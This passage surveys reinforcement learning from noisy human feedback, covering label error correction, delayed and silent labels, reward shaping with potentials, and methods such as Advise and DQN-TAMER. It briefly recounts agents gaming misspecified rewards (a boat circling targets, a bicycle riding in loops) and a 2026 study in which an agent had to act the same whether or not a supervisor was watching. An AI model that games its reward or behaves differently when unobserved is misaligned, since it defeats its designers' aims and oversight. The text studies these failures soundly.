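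Scores were no less reliable than binary labels when a difference of up to two points counted as agreement. Only 25.2% of scores were the same both times, but 58.2% were within one point of each other and 77.7% were within two. This tolerance makes agreement easier, but scores still compare reasonably well, because two random scores would fall within two points of each other about 40% of the time, while random binary labels would agree 50% of the time. Scores and binary labels also correlated about equally well with advantages, action values, and the ranking of the actions.

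Consistency also changed during the half hour. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average label moved by more than a twentieth of the scale between the two halves, and 48 of them became more generous. Ho and colleagues found the opposite, that praise faded, although here the robot didn't improve. A typical binary labeller's answers also differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the group, and a typical scorer's from those of 84%. A single value of C therefore describes a whole crowd only crudely.

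Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY to make use of the scores. It sorts each person's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. A 6 can therefore count as criticism from someone who usually gives 9. The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.2 points more than agents trained on binary labels, on a scale from −50 to 14. Agents trained on unfiltered scores did slightly worse than those trained on binary labels.

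The binary labels had no comparable filter, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The study gives little evidence that binary labels save effort, since participants took about 29 minutes with them and 30 with scores.

### Errors that weaken and errors that mislead

If errors are equally likely in both directions, they weaken the feedback without reversing it. When the correct label is f, either +1 or −1, the agent receives f with probability C and −f with probability 1−C. The average is

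$$C f + (1-C)(-f) = (2C-1)\,f$$

At C = 0.8, praise is worth +0.6 on average and criticism −0.6. The agent still prefers the same actions but takes longer to identify them. If it adds the labels to environment reward, a feedback weight of w has the same average effect as a weight of 0.6w with error-free labels.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, tested Deep COACH with 40% of the labels flipped in Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a rod upright. With unlimited labels, the agent still learned, but slowly. When they limited the number of labels, its performance got worse as training went on.

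Unequal errors can do more damage. Suppose the trainer in the corridor always praises steps to the right, but says "good" after half of the steps to the left. A step right is then worth +1 and a step left is worth 0 on average. TAMER would still step right, since it only compares predicted labels. A learner that adds labels up, with γ = 0.9, would step back and forth forever, because this positive reward cycle is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, while entering the goal from square 4 is worth only 1. With accurate labels, the pacing would be worth about −0.5.

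Errors that depend on the state can mislead any of these learners. If the trainer has a poor view of square 3 and gives the wrong label there six times in ten, "right" averages −0.2 and "left" averages +0.2. The agent learns to turn back at that square, and more labels make it more certain of that choice. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) has a noise model that includes errors like these, which change the agent's best policy.

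### Correcting for known error rates

Someone who knows e₊ and e₋ can replace the two labels with numbers that average out correctly. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give the formulas, where r₊ and r₋ are the true values of a good and a bad action:

$$\hat r(\text{“good”}) = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad \hat r(\text{“bad”}) = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

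For the lenient trainer, e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 0.5. With true values of +1 and −1, a "good" stays at +1 but a "bad" becomes −3. A step left now gets +1 half the time and −3 the other half, which averages to the correct value of −1, so the agent no longer gains by pacing.

Correcting the labels increases their variance. When the two error rates are equal, the corrected labels are ±1.67 at C = 0.8 and ±10 at C = 0.55. They are right on average, but at C = 0.55 one mistaken label can make an estimate very inaccurate. Wang and colleagues show that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the optimal values. Their upper bound on the experience it needs grows with 1/(1−e₊−e₋)², which is a factor of 2.8 at C = 0.8 and 100 at C = 0.55. When e₊ and e₋ add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the formulas divide by zero.

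They also tested the correction in Cart Pole, where every step normally earns +1 and a run lasts at most 200 steps. They flipped some of these rewards to −1. With 70% of them flipped, keeping the rod up earns −0.4 per step on average, so the agent earns the most by dropping it at once. Q-learning scored 57 with the uncorrected rewards and 178 with the corrected ones. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which stores its action values in a neural network, the correction raised the score from 17 to 186.

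The correction usually helped in Atari games too, but not always. In Seaquest with 30% noise, an agent that used the correction with its own estimates of the error rates scored 262, compared with 409 for an agent without the correction. All these tests used rewards from a program and artificial noise, so they show that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but not that human errors meet those assumptions.

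### Late labels

When an agent acts several times a second, a label arrives after the agent has moved on. The usual solution is to spread the label over recent actions in proportion to the chance that each was the one the person meant. Let p(d) be the probability density of a delay of d seconds. If a label arrives at time t, the probability that it refers to an action that ran from time t₁ to t₂ is

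$$c = \int_{t-t_2}^{t-t_1} p(d)\,\mathrm{d}d$$

Deep TAMER weights its squared error by this c. Warnell and colleagues used a window of delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. If every delay in that window is equally likely and each action lasts one second, the latest action gets 21% of the label and the three before it get 26% each. The TurtleBot trained with COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the same window would cover about 115 actions.

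Under a flat window, a delay of 3.9 seconds is as likely as one of half a second. Griffith and colleagues leave delay to future work but suggest starting from a method by Knox and Stone that uses gamma distributions. A gamma distribution can rise from zero to a peak and then tail off, which fits people who usually answer quickly but occasionally take much longer.

Spreading each label over several actions works if the agent's behaviour varies enough. The intended action gets a share of every label meant for it, while the actions around it keep changing, so the shares they wrongly receive tend to average out. The method fails when an agent alternates strictly between left and right. If each action lasts one second, 53% of each label goes to one direction and 47% to the other, so the labels barely indicate which direction the person liked.

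Labels assigned to the wrong action have much the same effect as wrong labels. If the consistency C is 0.9 but a third of the labels are assigned to unrelated actions, where they are right only half the time, the effective consistency is about 0.77. Where the task allows it, the simplest remedy is to make the agent wait for each label before acting again. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by not starting the next clip until the participant had answered.

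### What silence can mean

Advise leaves the surplus unchanged when the trainer is silent. This is safe if the trainer has left the room, but it discards information if the trainer is still watching. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a series of user studies, found that some trainers are readier to praise than to punish, and others the reverse. If a trainer praises nearly every correct step, silence probably means the step was wrong.

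Loftin and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), which treats silence as a third label with its own probabilities. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct steps, criticises 10% of wrong ones, and otherwise stays silent. The probability of silence is then 0.2 after a correct step and 0.9 after a wrong one. One silence therefore multiplies the odds that the step was wrong by 4.5, which makes it slightly more informative than an explicit label at C = 0.8. If a trainer mostly criticises, silence is instead evidence that the step was correct.

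SABL needs the trainer's habits specified in advance. A variant, I-SABL, infers them from the feedback so far. In user studies, both learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. The task was a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation and makes one choice that doesn't affect what it sees next. Results were similar with simulated trainers, both on this task and on tasks with sequences of actions.

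This approach can go wrong when the trainer stops watching. If the trainer in the example leaves, the agent will treat the silence as criticism, and two silences after a correct step are enough for it to assign a 95% probability to the step being wrong. Cobot's users may also have stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied, and an agent that had learned to treat their early silences as disapproval would then have abandoned the behaviour they liked. Griffith and colleagues mention that earlier researchers added a drift parameter to allow for people giving less feedback over time. That helps with a gradual decline, but a sudden departure is harder to distinguish from a run of mistakes.

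I-SABL also assumes that people try to praise only the best action. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, argue that people often can't tell the best action from the next best. In their model, the probability of praise falls off gradually with the distance between the agent's action a and the trainer's favourite, λ:

$$P(\text{“good”}) = \mu_+\, e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

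μ₊ is how often the trainer praises the favourite action, and σ sets how tolerant the trainer is. With μ₊ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the trainer praises the favourite 90% of the time, its neighbour 55%, and the action after that 12%. Criticism becomes more frequent with distance from the favourite in a similar way, up to a separate maximum, and the rest of the time the trainer gives no feedback. The algorithm, ABLUF, estimates λ and σ while it learns and averages over the possible rates of praise and criticism.

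He and colleagues ran both of their main experiments with people, 40 in each, which is unusual in this literature. In one, participants trained a virtual dog to catch rats. In the other, students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they liked for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed 6.0 steps per situation to find the preferred level, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 14.7 for an algorithm that scored the labels as +1, −1 and 0. Students who set the level themselves needed 7.9 steps, apparently because they overshot and had to compare similar levels. ABLUF needs actions that lie on a scale, as brightness levels do, whereas actions such as "raise a topic" and "start a roll call" have no obvious distance between them.

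### Estimating the error rate during training

In most applications nobody knows C, e₊ or e₋. Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by majority vote. If an action in some state has received nine "good" labels and one "bad", their method takes "good" as the truth and counts one error. Adding up these counts over all states gives the estimates of e₊ and e₋. The method needs repeated labels for the same action and a true answer that doesn't change. If people praised an action less as the agent improved, the method would treat the change as noise.

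Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, use the agent's own experience as a second opinion. Their extension of Advise keeps a separate C for each trainer. For each action, it combines the agent's policy with the trainer's labels into a probability P₁ that the action is the best one. It then updates the trainer's consistency:

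$$C \leftarrow \frac{P_1\,g + (1-P_1)\,b}{g+b}$$

If P₁ is 0.9 and the trainer has given three "good" labels and one "bad", the new estimate of C is (2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. Because a new C changes P₁, the algorithm repeats the two steps several times. It then averages the results over the states the agent visits.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each gave feedback on a fifth of the actions. The estimates of C converged to the true values for all eight trainers, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. A trainer with C = 0.2 was as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what that trainer recommended. When the agent instead assumed C = 0.8, the same trainer's feedback severely harmed its learning.

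This only works if the environment reward reflects what people want the agent to do. In the boat race described at the start, the reward favoured hitting targets over finishing. If a spectator kept objecting, their feedback would conflict with the agent's experience, and the algorithm would lower its estimate of the spectator's consistency. If that estimate fell below 0.5, the algorithm would start to count the objections as praise. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a low estimate should prompt the people in charge to check the reward as well as the trainer. That seems essential, since either could be the cause.

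CANDERE-COACH needs no environment reward. It filters the labels given to Deep COACH, using a classifier that predicts the label for each state and action. Li and colleagues first train the classifier on a few dozen labels known to be correct. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a batch of stored labels and ranks them by how well they fit the classifier's predictions. If 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps the 70% that fit best. It also flips some of the labels that fit worst, since the opposite of a wrong binary label is the right one. Both the policy and the classifier then learn from the cleaned batch.

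In the experiments, a scripted teacher labeled an action "good" only if it matched the action of an expert policy. The researchers then flipped labels at random and gave the algorithm the proportion flipped. With 30% noise and a limited number of labels, the algorithm clearly beat plain Deep COACH in Cart Pole, in a grid world where the agent fetches a key to open a door, and in a simulated moon landing. With 40% noise it still did best, but its performance was unstable in Cart Pole, and its average score in the landing task stayed below the threshold for success.

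Retraining the classifier makes the filtered labels much more accurate. In Cart Pole, with 30% noise and 25 clean labels to start from, a fixed classifier left about 70% of the labels correct, no better than before filtering. A classifier that kept learning raised this to about 95%. The method still worked when 10% or 20% of the starting labels were wrong, but its performance began to fall at 30%.

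Li and colleagues leave uneven noise and human trainers to future work, and both could cause problems. The filter finds errors because random mistakes don't fit the pattern of the other labels. If a trainer makes the same mistake whenever the lander tilts left, the classifier may learn the mistake as part of the pattern and start to reject correct labels.

### Noisy judges in 2026

Recent work applies the same methods to language models that act as agents, often with a program giving the yes or no. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent that operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. After each task, a second model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the task was done. The researchers measured this judge's error rates on a separate set of tasks with known outcomes, and used them to correct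 its verdict v, which is 1 for "done" and 0 for "not done":

$$\hat r = \frac{v - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

This is Wang's formula with true values of 1 and 0. With a separate agent for each operating system, the success rates were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
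| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction helped on all three tasks, but it's hard to credit this to the removal of bias. Each task ends with a single verdict. If the error rates are fixed, the average uncorrected reward is e₋ + (1−e₊−e₋) times the success rate, so the policy with the highest success rate still earns the most. The correction only shifts and stretches the reward, and Sumyk and Kosovan note that such changes make no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation. The gain may come from the size of the updates, or partly from chance.

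In the corridor and Cart Pole, by contrast, the agent receives a label at every step and can change how many it collects, so a constant error in each label can make it worthwhile to prolong a run or cut it short. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens, in which case the measured rates no longer apply.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) studied false warnings but not missed ones. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, moved through small grid worlds with hidden hazards. A program warned it after every dangerous step and also after a proportion p of the safe ones. After every three episodes, the model reviewed the warnings and rewrote its safety rules.

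Labels that always warn of real danger but also give false alarms on half of all visits to safe steps are far more useful than labels with C = 0.5, which are no better than coin tosses. One visit without a warning proves that a step is safe. Each visit with a warning doubles the odds of danger, so five in a row raise them from even to 32 to 1.

At a noise level of p = 0.5, the agent kept an average of 85% of its noise-free safety performance across five environments, and in two of them it lost nothing. In the hardest environment, where the agent had to behave the same whether or not a supervisor was present, performance fell to 41% of the noise-free level once p reached 0.2. In one environment, the agent failed at p = 0.05 but recovered at higher noise levels. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms misled the model, while frequent ones led it to distrust single warnings. Consistent with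 this, some of its later rules required a warning in at least two episodes before an action counted as dangerous. But each run had only nine episodes, so chance could also explain the failure at p = 0.05.

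## Ways to combine feedback with environment reward

Feedback can influence how an agent updates its estimates, how it chooses actions, or both. Suppose the agent in the corridor reaches square 3 partway through training. It has learned inaccurate action values from its own experience, 0.4 for stepping right and 0.5 for stepping left. A trainer has praised steps to the right and criticised steps to the left, so the predicted feedback Ĥ is +1 for right and −1 for left. The feedback weight w is 0.1.

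*Reward shaping* trains the agent on the weighted sum introduced earlier, R + wĤ. A step to the right earns an extra 0.1, and a step to the left loses 0.1. The agent still steps left at first, because the feedback changes its action values only through later updates.

*Action biasing* leaves the reward alone and adds the feedback only at the moment of choice:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a)\,]$$

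The action "right" now scores 0.5 and "left" scores 0.4, so the agent immediately steps right. The action values still estimate only environment reward, and the trainer's influence on the choice ends when w reaches 0. A variant called *Q augmentation* uses the sum Q + wĤ to update the action values as well as to choose actions.

*Control sharing* lets the feedback make the whole decision some of the time:

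$$P\big(a = \arg\max_{a} \hat H(s,a)\big) = \min(w, 1)$$

With w = 0.1, the agent takes the action with the best predicted feedback one time in ten and otherwise chooses as it would without a trainer. These names come from Knox and Stone (2012), *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, where "MDP reward" means environment reward.

*Policy shaping*, which Griffith and colleagues proposed, turns the feedback into a second policy and multiplies it with the agent's own:

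$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_R(a \mid s)\,\pi_F(a \mid s)$$

Here π_R comes from environment reward and π_F from the labels. Suppose the agent can step left or right. Its experience gives right a 40% chance of being the best action, and one "good" label for right from a trainer with C = 0.8 gives right an 80% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for right and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for left, so the agent steps right with probability 0.32/0.44, or about 73%.

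### Which additions leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping can change which policy earns the most reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

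Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in potential from one state to the next:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings a penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of -2, the same as without the bonus.

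The proof adds up the bonuses over a run from state s₀ to state s_T. Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\,\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\,] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the goal has potential 0, every run from s₀ to the goal gains −Φ(s₀), whatever route it takes. In a run that never ends, the term with γ^T goes to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. All policies therefore gain the same amount from a given start, so their ranking doesn't change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses the condition on the goal, because a potential that the agent learns won't be 0 there unless the designer forces it to be.

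Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of change is safe in every task except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a result similar to the first half of the theorem in 1975, and Ng, Harada and Russell with the converse. Many other bonuses are still harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of harmless changes for each task, but a designer has to know how the task works to use that set.

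The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent finds the best policy. A potential helps the agent learn faster when it is close to the true state values. If the corridor's potentials are its state values under "always right", with 0 for the goal, every step earns exactly its advantage, which is 0 for a step right and negative for a step left. The agent can then find the best action in each square by looking only at the next reward.

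### Why human labels are not potentials

When γ is 1, bonuses that come from a potential add up to zero around any route that returns to its start, but human labels don't, as in the loop through the dog's garden. Even a single label can break the rule. If the agent walks into the wall at square 1, it stays where it is, so the potential doesn't change and the bonus has to be 0, but the trainer will probably say "bad". That label does no damage here, but it breaks the rule because people judge the action, while the bonus depends only on where the agent was and where it ends up.

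There is one reading of feedback under which adding it to the reward is safe. When an action always leads to the same next state, its advantage under a fixed policy is R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s). Adding advantages to the environment reward with weight w then gives

$$R + wA = (1+w)\,R + w\,[\,\gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The first term multiplies the environment reward by a positive number, and the second has the form of a bonus with potential wV. Neither changes which policy is best, so feedback that matched these advantages exactly, in size as well as sign, could not mislead the agent. But a yes-or-no label gives only the sign. In the dog's garden, the four right steps have advantage 0 under the best policy and the two wrong steps have negative advantages, so a lap loses value. If each label counts as +1 or −1 instead, the four right steps outweigh the two wrong ones.

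Researchers have tried to convert human advice into potentials. In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora and colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so advice can recommend an action directly. An ordinary potential, Φ(s), lowers all the action values in a state by the same amount, which preserves their order. But Φ(s,a) lowers them by different amounts, so the agent has to add it back when choosing an action. This method closely resembles Q augmentation, and Knox and Stone show that the two are equivalent under certain conditions.

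*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) went further and let the agent learn a potential from any extra reward, using a second value function. Later work found a flaw in this method, so it doesn't provide the guarantee. A potential can change during training, as long as each bonus uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues) demonstrated a potential-based method with people who advised a Mario-playing agent while it learned.

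The guarantee is also useful only to the extent that the environment reward measures what people want. In the boat race, the best policy under the measured reward was to keep hitting targets, and a bonus based on a potential would have kept that policy the best. A spectator who wanted the boat to finish would need feedback that changes the best policy. Most of the methods below share this limit, because they use feedback to speed up learning and define success by the environment reward.

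### Eight techniques compared

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to use feedback from a trainer who had already finished. They used the Mountain Car task, where every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top of the hill. From a group of 19 trainers, they took two feedback models Ĥ, one from the trainer whose agent had performed best and one from a trainer whose agent had performed near the middle of the group. The agent learned with SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that passes each correction back over several earlier steps. They ran each technique at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run. For techniques that needed a setting such as w, they tried four to six values and reported the best.

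| Technique | How the feedback enters | Total reward compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds wĤ to Q when choosing | Highest of all with both models |
| Control sharing | Follows Ĥ with probability w | Second highest |
| Reward shaping | Adds wĤ to the reward | Higher with both models |
| Q augmentation | Adds wĤ to Q everywhere | Higher with both models |
| Initial values | Trains Q to match a multiple of Ĥ before learning starts | Slightly higher at best |
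| Potential | Uses the highest Ĥ in each state as Φ | Little effect |
| Extra action | Adds "do what Ĥ recommends" to the list of actions | Higher with one model, much lower with the other |
| Extra input | Gives Ĥ to the function that estimates Q | Lower with both models |

The corridor shows why the potential had so little effect. If the trainer praises the right move in every square, the highest predicted label is +1 in every square, so the potential is the same everywhere and gives the agent no direction. Knox and Stone also conclude from their results that the agent could learn from the labels which action was better within a state, but almost nothing about which states were better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states are better.

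The table's results come from a learner whose action values all started near −120, roughly the return of a good policy. Starting the values at 0 improved the learner's performance without feedback but made nearly every technique perform worse. Every step gives a reward of −1, so values that start at 0 can only fall. When the agent tries an action that the feedback recommends, that action's value drops below the values of actions it has never tried. The agent's estimates then favor the untried actions over the recommended one, and it can correct their values only by taking the actions the trainer disliked.

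Three of the four most successful techniques used a weight that shrank by 2% after every episode. The shrinking weight is especially important for reward shaping because it eventually removes the added reward, which could otherwise change which policy is best.

In 2012, Knox and Stone repeated the test with the four best techniques and added Cart Pole, using feedback from one of the researchers. A technique passed if it beat both the learner without feedback and an agent that followed Ĥ alone, in total reward and in performance at the end. Action biasing and control sharing passed in both tasks. Q augmentation passed in Cart Pole but did significantly worse than the other two. Reward shaping made no significant difference in Cart Pole, even with its best weight. The techniques also ranked in this order when the researchers compared how well they worked with a badly chosen weight.

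Techniques did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they affected the learning update. Q augmentation does both, and its results fell in between. The corridor shows the problem with adding feedback to the update. With w = 1 and praise for every step, an agent that walks straight from square 1 to the goal has an expected return of 4.17, of which 3.44 is praise and 0.729 is environment reward. When w fades, the agent has to unlearn most of its estimate of that return. With action biasing, the estimate approaches 0.729 from the start and stays there.

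This is good evidence for action biasing in small tasks with a competent trainer. But it comes from only two tasks, three feedback models and one learning algorithm, and in every experiment the trainer had stopped giving feedback before the agent began to learn from environment reward.

### Trainers who step in during learning

A trainer who watches the agent learn may want to correct it halfway through, when a weight that has been fading since the first episode may be close to 0. Knox and Stone therefore gave each part of the task its own weight, which depends on how recently the trainer has been active there. In the corridor, each action in each square would have its own number e. It rises by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, whenever the agent takes that action in that square while the trainer is active, and otherwise fades. The weight is w = c·e, where the constant c is the maximum weight. For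 tasks with continuous states, they give each of a set of overlapping regions its own e and average the values for the regions the agent is in.

Agents trained with action biasing or control sharing earned more reward than the learner without feedback in both Mountain Car and Cart Pole. In Cart Pole, the smallest gain relative to the variation between runs was for control sharing when feedback began after 25 episodes, and it still almost doubled the reward. One of the researchers gave the feedback and trained only three agents in each condition, which was too few to show statistical significance.

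Training from the start worked better than training later, but when the trainer arrived late, keeping what the agent had already learned helped. Knox and Stone compared the late-trained agents, counting only the episodes after the trainer arrived, with agents trained from scratch over the same number of episodes. The late-trained agents did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, even though they had received fewer episodes of training.

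In live training, control sharing can also make it hard for the trainer to tell which actions to praise. It switches abruptly between two policies, so the agent may mix good and bad actions within a short time. Action biasing changes behaviour more gradually.

### Multiplying policies in Advise

All of these techniques need someone to choose w and a schedule for reducing it. Advise, the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues built on policy shaping, instead sets the balance by how certain each source is. It computes the feedback policy π_F from the surplus of "good" over "bad" labels and an estimate of C. It computes π_R with *Bayesian Q-learning*, which stores a bell curve for each action value instead of a single number. The agent draws a value from each curve many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. If the action "right" is highest in 700 of 1,000 draws, π_R gives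 it a probability of 0.7.

With two actions, multiplying the policies means multiplying the odds. Suppose that in square 3 the trainer has given three "good" labels for stepping right and no "bad" ones, with C = 0.8. The labels then give odds of 64 to 1 for stepping right. Early in training, the agent's experience gives even odds, so it steps right about 98% of the time. If much more experience later gives odds of 99 to 1 for stepping left, the combined odds for stepping right are 64 to 99, and the agent steps right only 39% of the time, without anyone having to lower the weight on the labels. A source that gives even odds leaves the other source's odds unchanged.

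This balance depends on accurate estimates of certainty. Bayesian Q-learning tends to become confident too soon, which would make it outweigh the labels, so Griffith and colleagues tuned its exploration by hand for each game. Multiplication also assumes that the two sources make independent errors.

Advise was tested on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, on a five-by-five grid, the player had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a four-by-four grid, a frog had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. The reward was +500 for winning, −500 for losing, and −1 for each time step. A program stood in for the human trainer, using a hand-made list of the best action in every state. The frequency (L) and accuracy (C) of its feedback could be set to any value.

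The researchers compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, adding each to the same Bayesian Q-learning agent. The figures below are averages over 500 runs of 300 episodes. They show the total reward relative to the agent without feedback, scaled by the maximum possible, so 0 means the feedback made no difference and a negative number means it lowered the reward.

| Feedback | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
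|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Unreliable (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
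| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

(The paper's own table swaps the L and C values for rare and unreliable feedback, but its text and graphs match the values here.)

Advise did best in six of the eight cases. Its clearest advantage was with unreliable feedback in Pac-Man, where it lost almost no performance while the other three techniques lost a lot. At C = 0.55 a single label barely changes the odds, so the feedback had little effect on Advise, whereas the other techniques counted each label in full. The harm was greatest for control sharing because it let the feedback alone determine the action, even when there was little evidence for that action.

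In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, Advise scored 0.13, below both action biasing (0.25) and reward shaping (0.17). Griffith and colleagues suggest that the labels came often enough to correct for action biasing's excessive reliance on them, so the method gave the agent an extra push toward the goal without trapping it in loops. Action biasing also scored higher than Advise in Frogger with unreliable feedback, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

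With reward shaping, the agent got stuck in loops when labels were rare or wrong. In Frogger this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers used a value of 1, compared with 500 for winning. In Pac-Man they could use 100, because the ghost broke the loops. Pac-Man would go back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost approached and drove him away.

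The comparison favored Advise in one way: it received the true C in every condition, while the other techniques kept parameters that the researchers had tuned for ideal feedback. A further test of label values confirmed that action biasing can do better than it does in the table if its parameters are tuned separately. But a designer who doesn't know how reliable a trainer is would have to guess those parameters.

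The designer would have to guess C as well. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with wrong estimates of C, with L = 0.5 and a true C of 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than without feedback. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value in both games. That fits the Pac-Man result above, where action biasing did well by giving moderate feedback more weight than the probabilities justified.

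Overestimating C is still risky. If the estimate is exactly 1, a single "bad" gives an action a probability of 0, and no evidence from environment reward can raise it, since 0 times anything is 0. The agent then stops taking the action, so if the label was a mistake, it never gets the label that would correct it. More frequent labels on the other actions might eventually expose the error, but when labels are rare, the error remains for a long time. Griffith and colleagues note that the danger is greater when feedback is rare and recommend an estimate slightly above the true value.

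### DQN-TAMER

Action biasing also works with neural networks, as Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) showed in *DQN-TAMER*. Their agent has two separate networks, a deep Q-network trained on environment reward and a Deep TAMER network trained on the person's labels. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state and takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + wĤ(s,a). Some of the time it takes a random action instead, at first in 30% of steps and later in 10%.
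2. It multiplies w, which starts at 1, by 0.9999.
3. If a label has arrived, it attaches the label to the last few actions and updates the feedback network.
4. At regular intervals, it updates the Q-network from stored rewards and the feedback network from stored labels.

The original formula also has a weight on Q, which the researchers kept at 1. With w = 0 the agent is an ordinary deep Q-network, and with no weight on Q it is Deep TAMER. The feedback weight halves about every 6,900 steps and falls to 1% of its starting value after about 46,000. Each network trains only on its own signal, so a wrong label can lead the agent to a bad action but can't enter its estimate of environment reward.

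Arakawa and colleagues used a program to simulate imperfect human feedback. After each action, it gave +1 if the agent had moved closer to the goal and −1 if not, though sometimes it gave no label. Of the labels it gave, 30% arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The agent wasn't given these proportions and treated all three delays as equally likely. In some tests, the program stopped giving labels after 30 episodes.

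The first task was a maze on an eight-by-eight grid with the goal five squares from the start. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step. It knew its coordinates in one version and saw only the eight squares around it in a harder one. The second task was Taxi, on a five-by-five grid, where the agent had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The right direction changes once the passenger is in the car, and the program's labels changed accordingly.

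The learning curves average 30 runs of each condition, excluding extreme results. In the maze, a deep Q-network that added the labels to its reward learned faster than one without labels when the labels arrived on time, but not when they were delayed. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when labels were rare. After the labels stopped, it made no further progress in either task, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from environment reward and beat all the alternatives.

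Adding labels to the reward may have worked well without delay partly because of the rule the program used to give them. If the potential of a square is minus its distance from the goal, a step closer raises it by 1 and a step away lowers it by 1. When γ is close to 1, the program's labels are therefore almost exactly the kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. A late label goes to a different step, which breaks that pattern. Real trainers' praise doesn't cancel out when the agent moves in a loop, so it might have caused trouble for the added-reward agent even without a delay.

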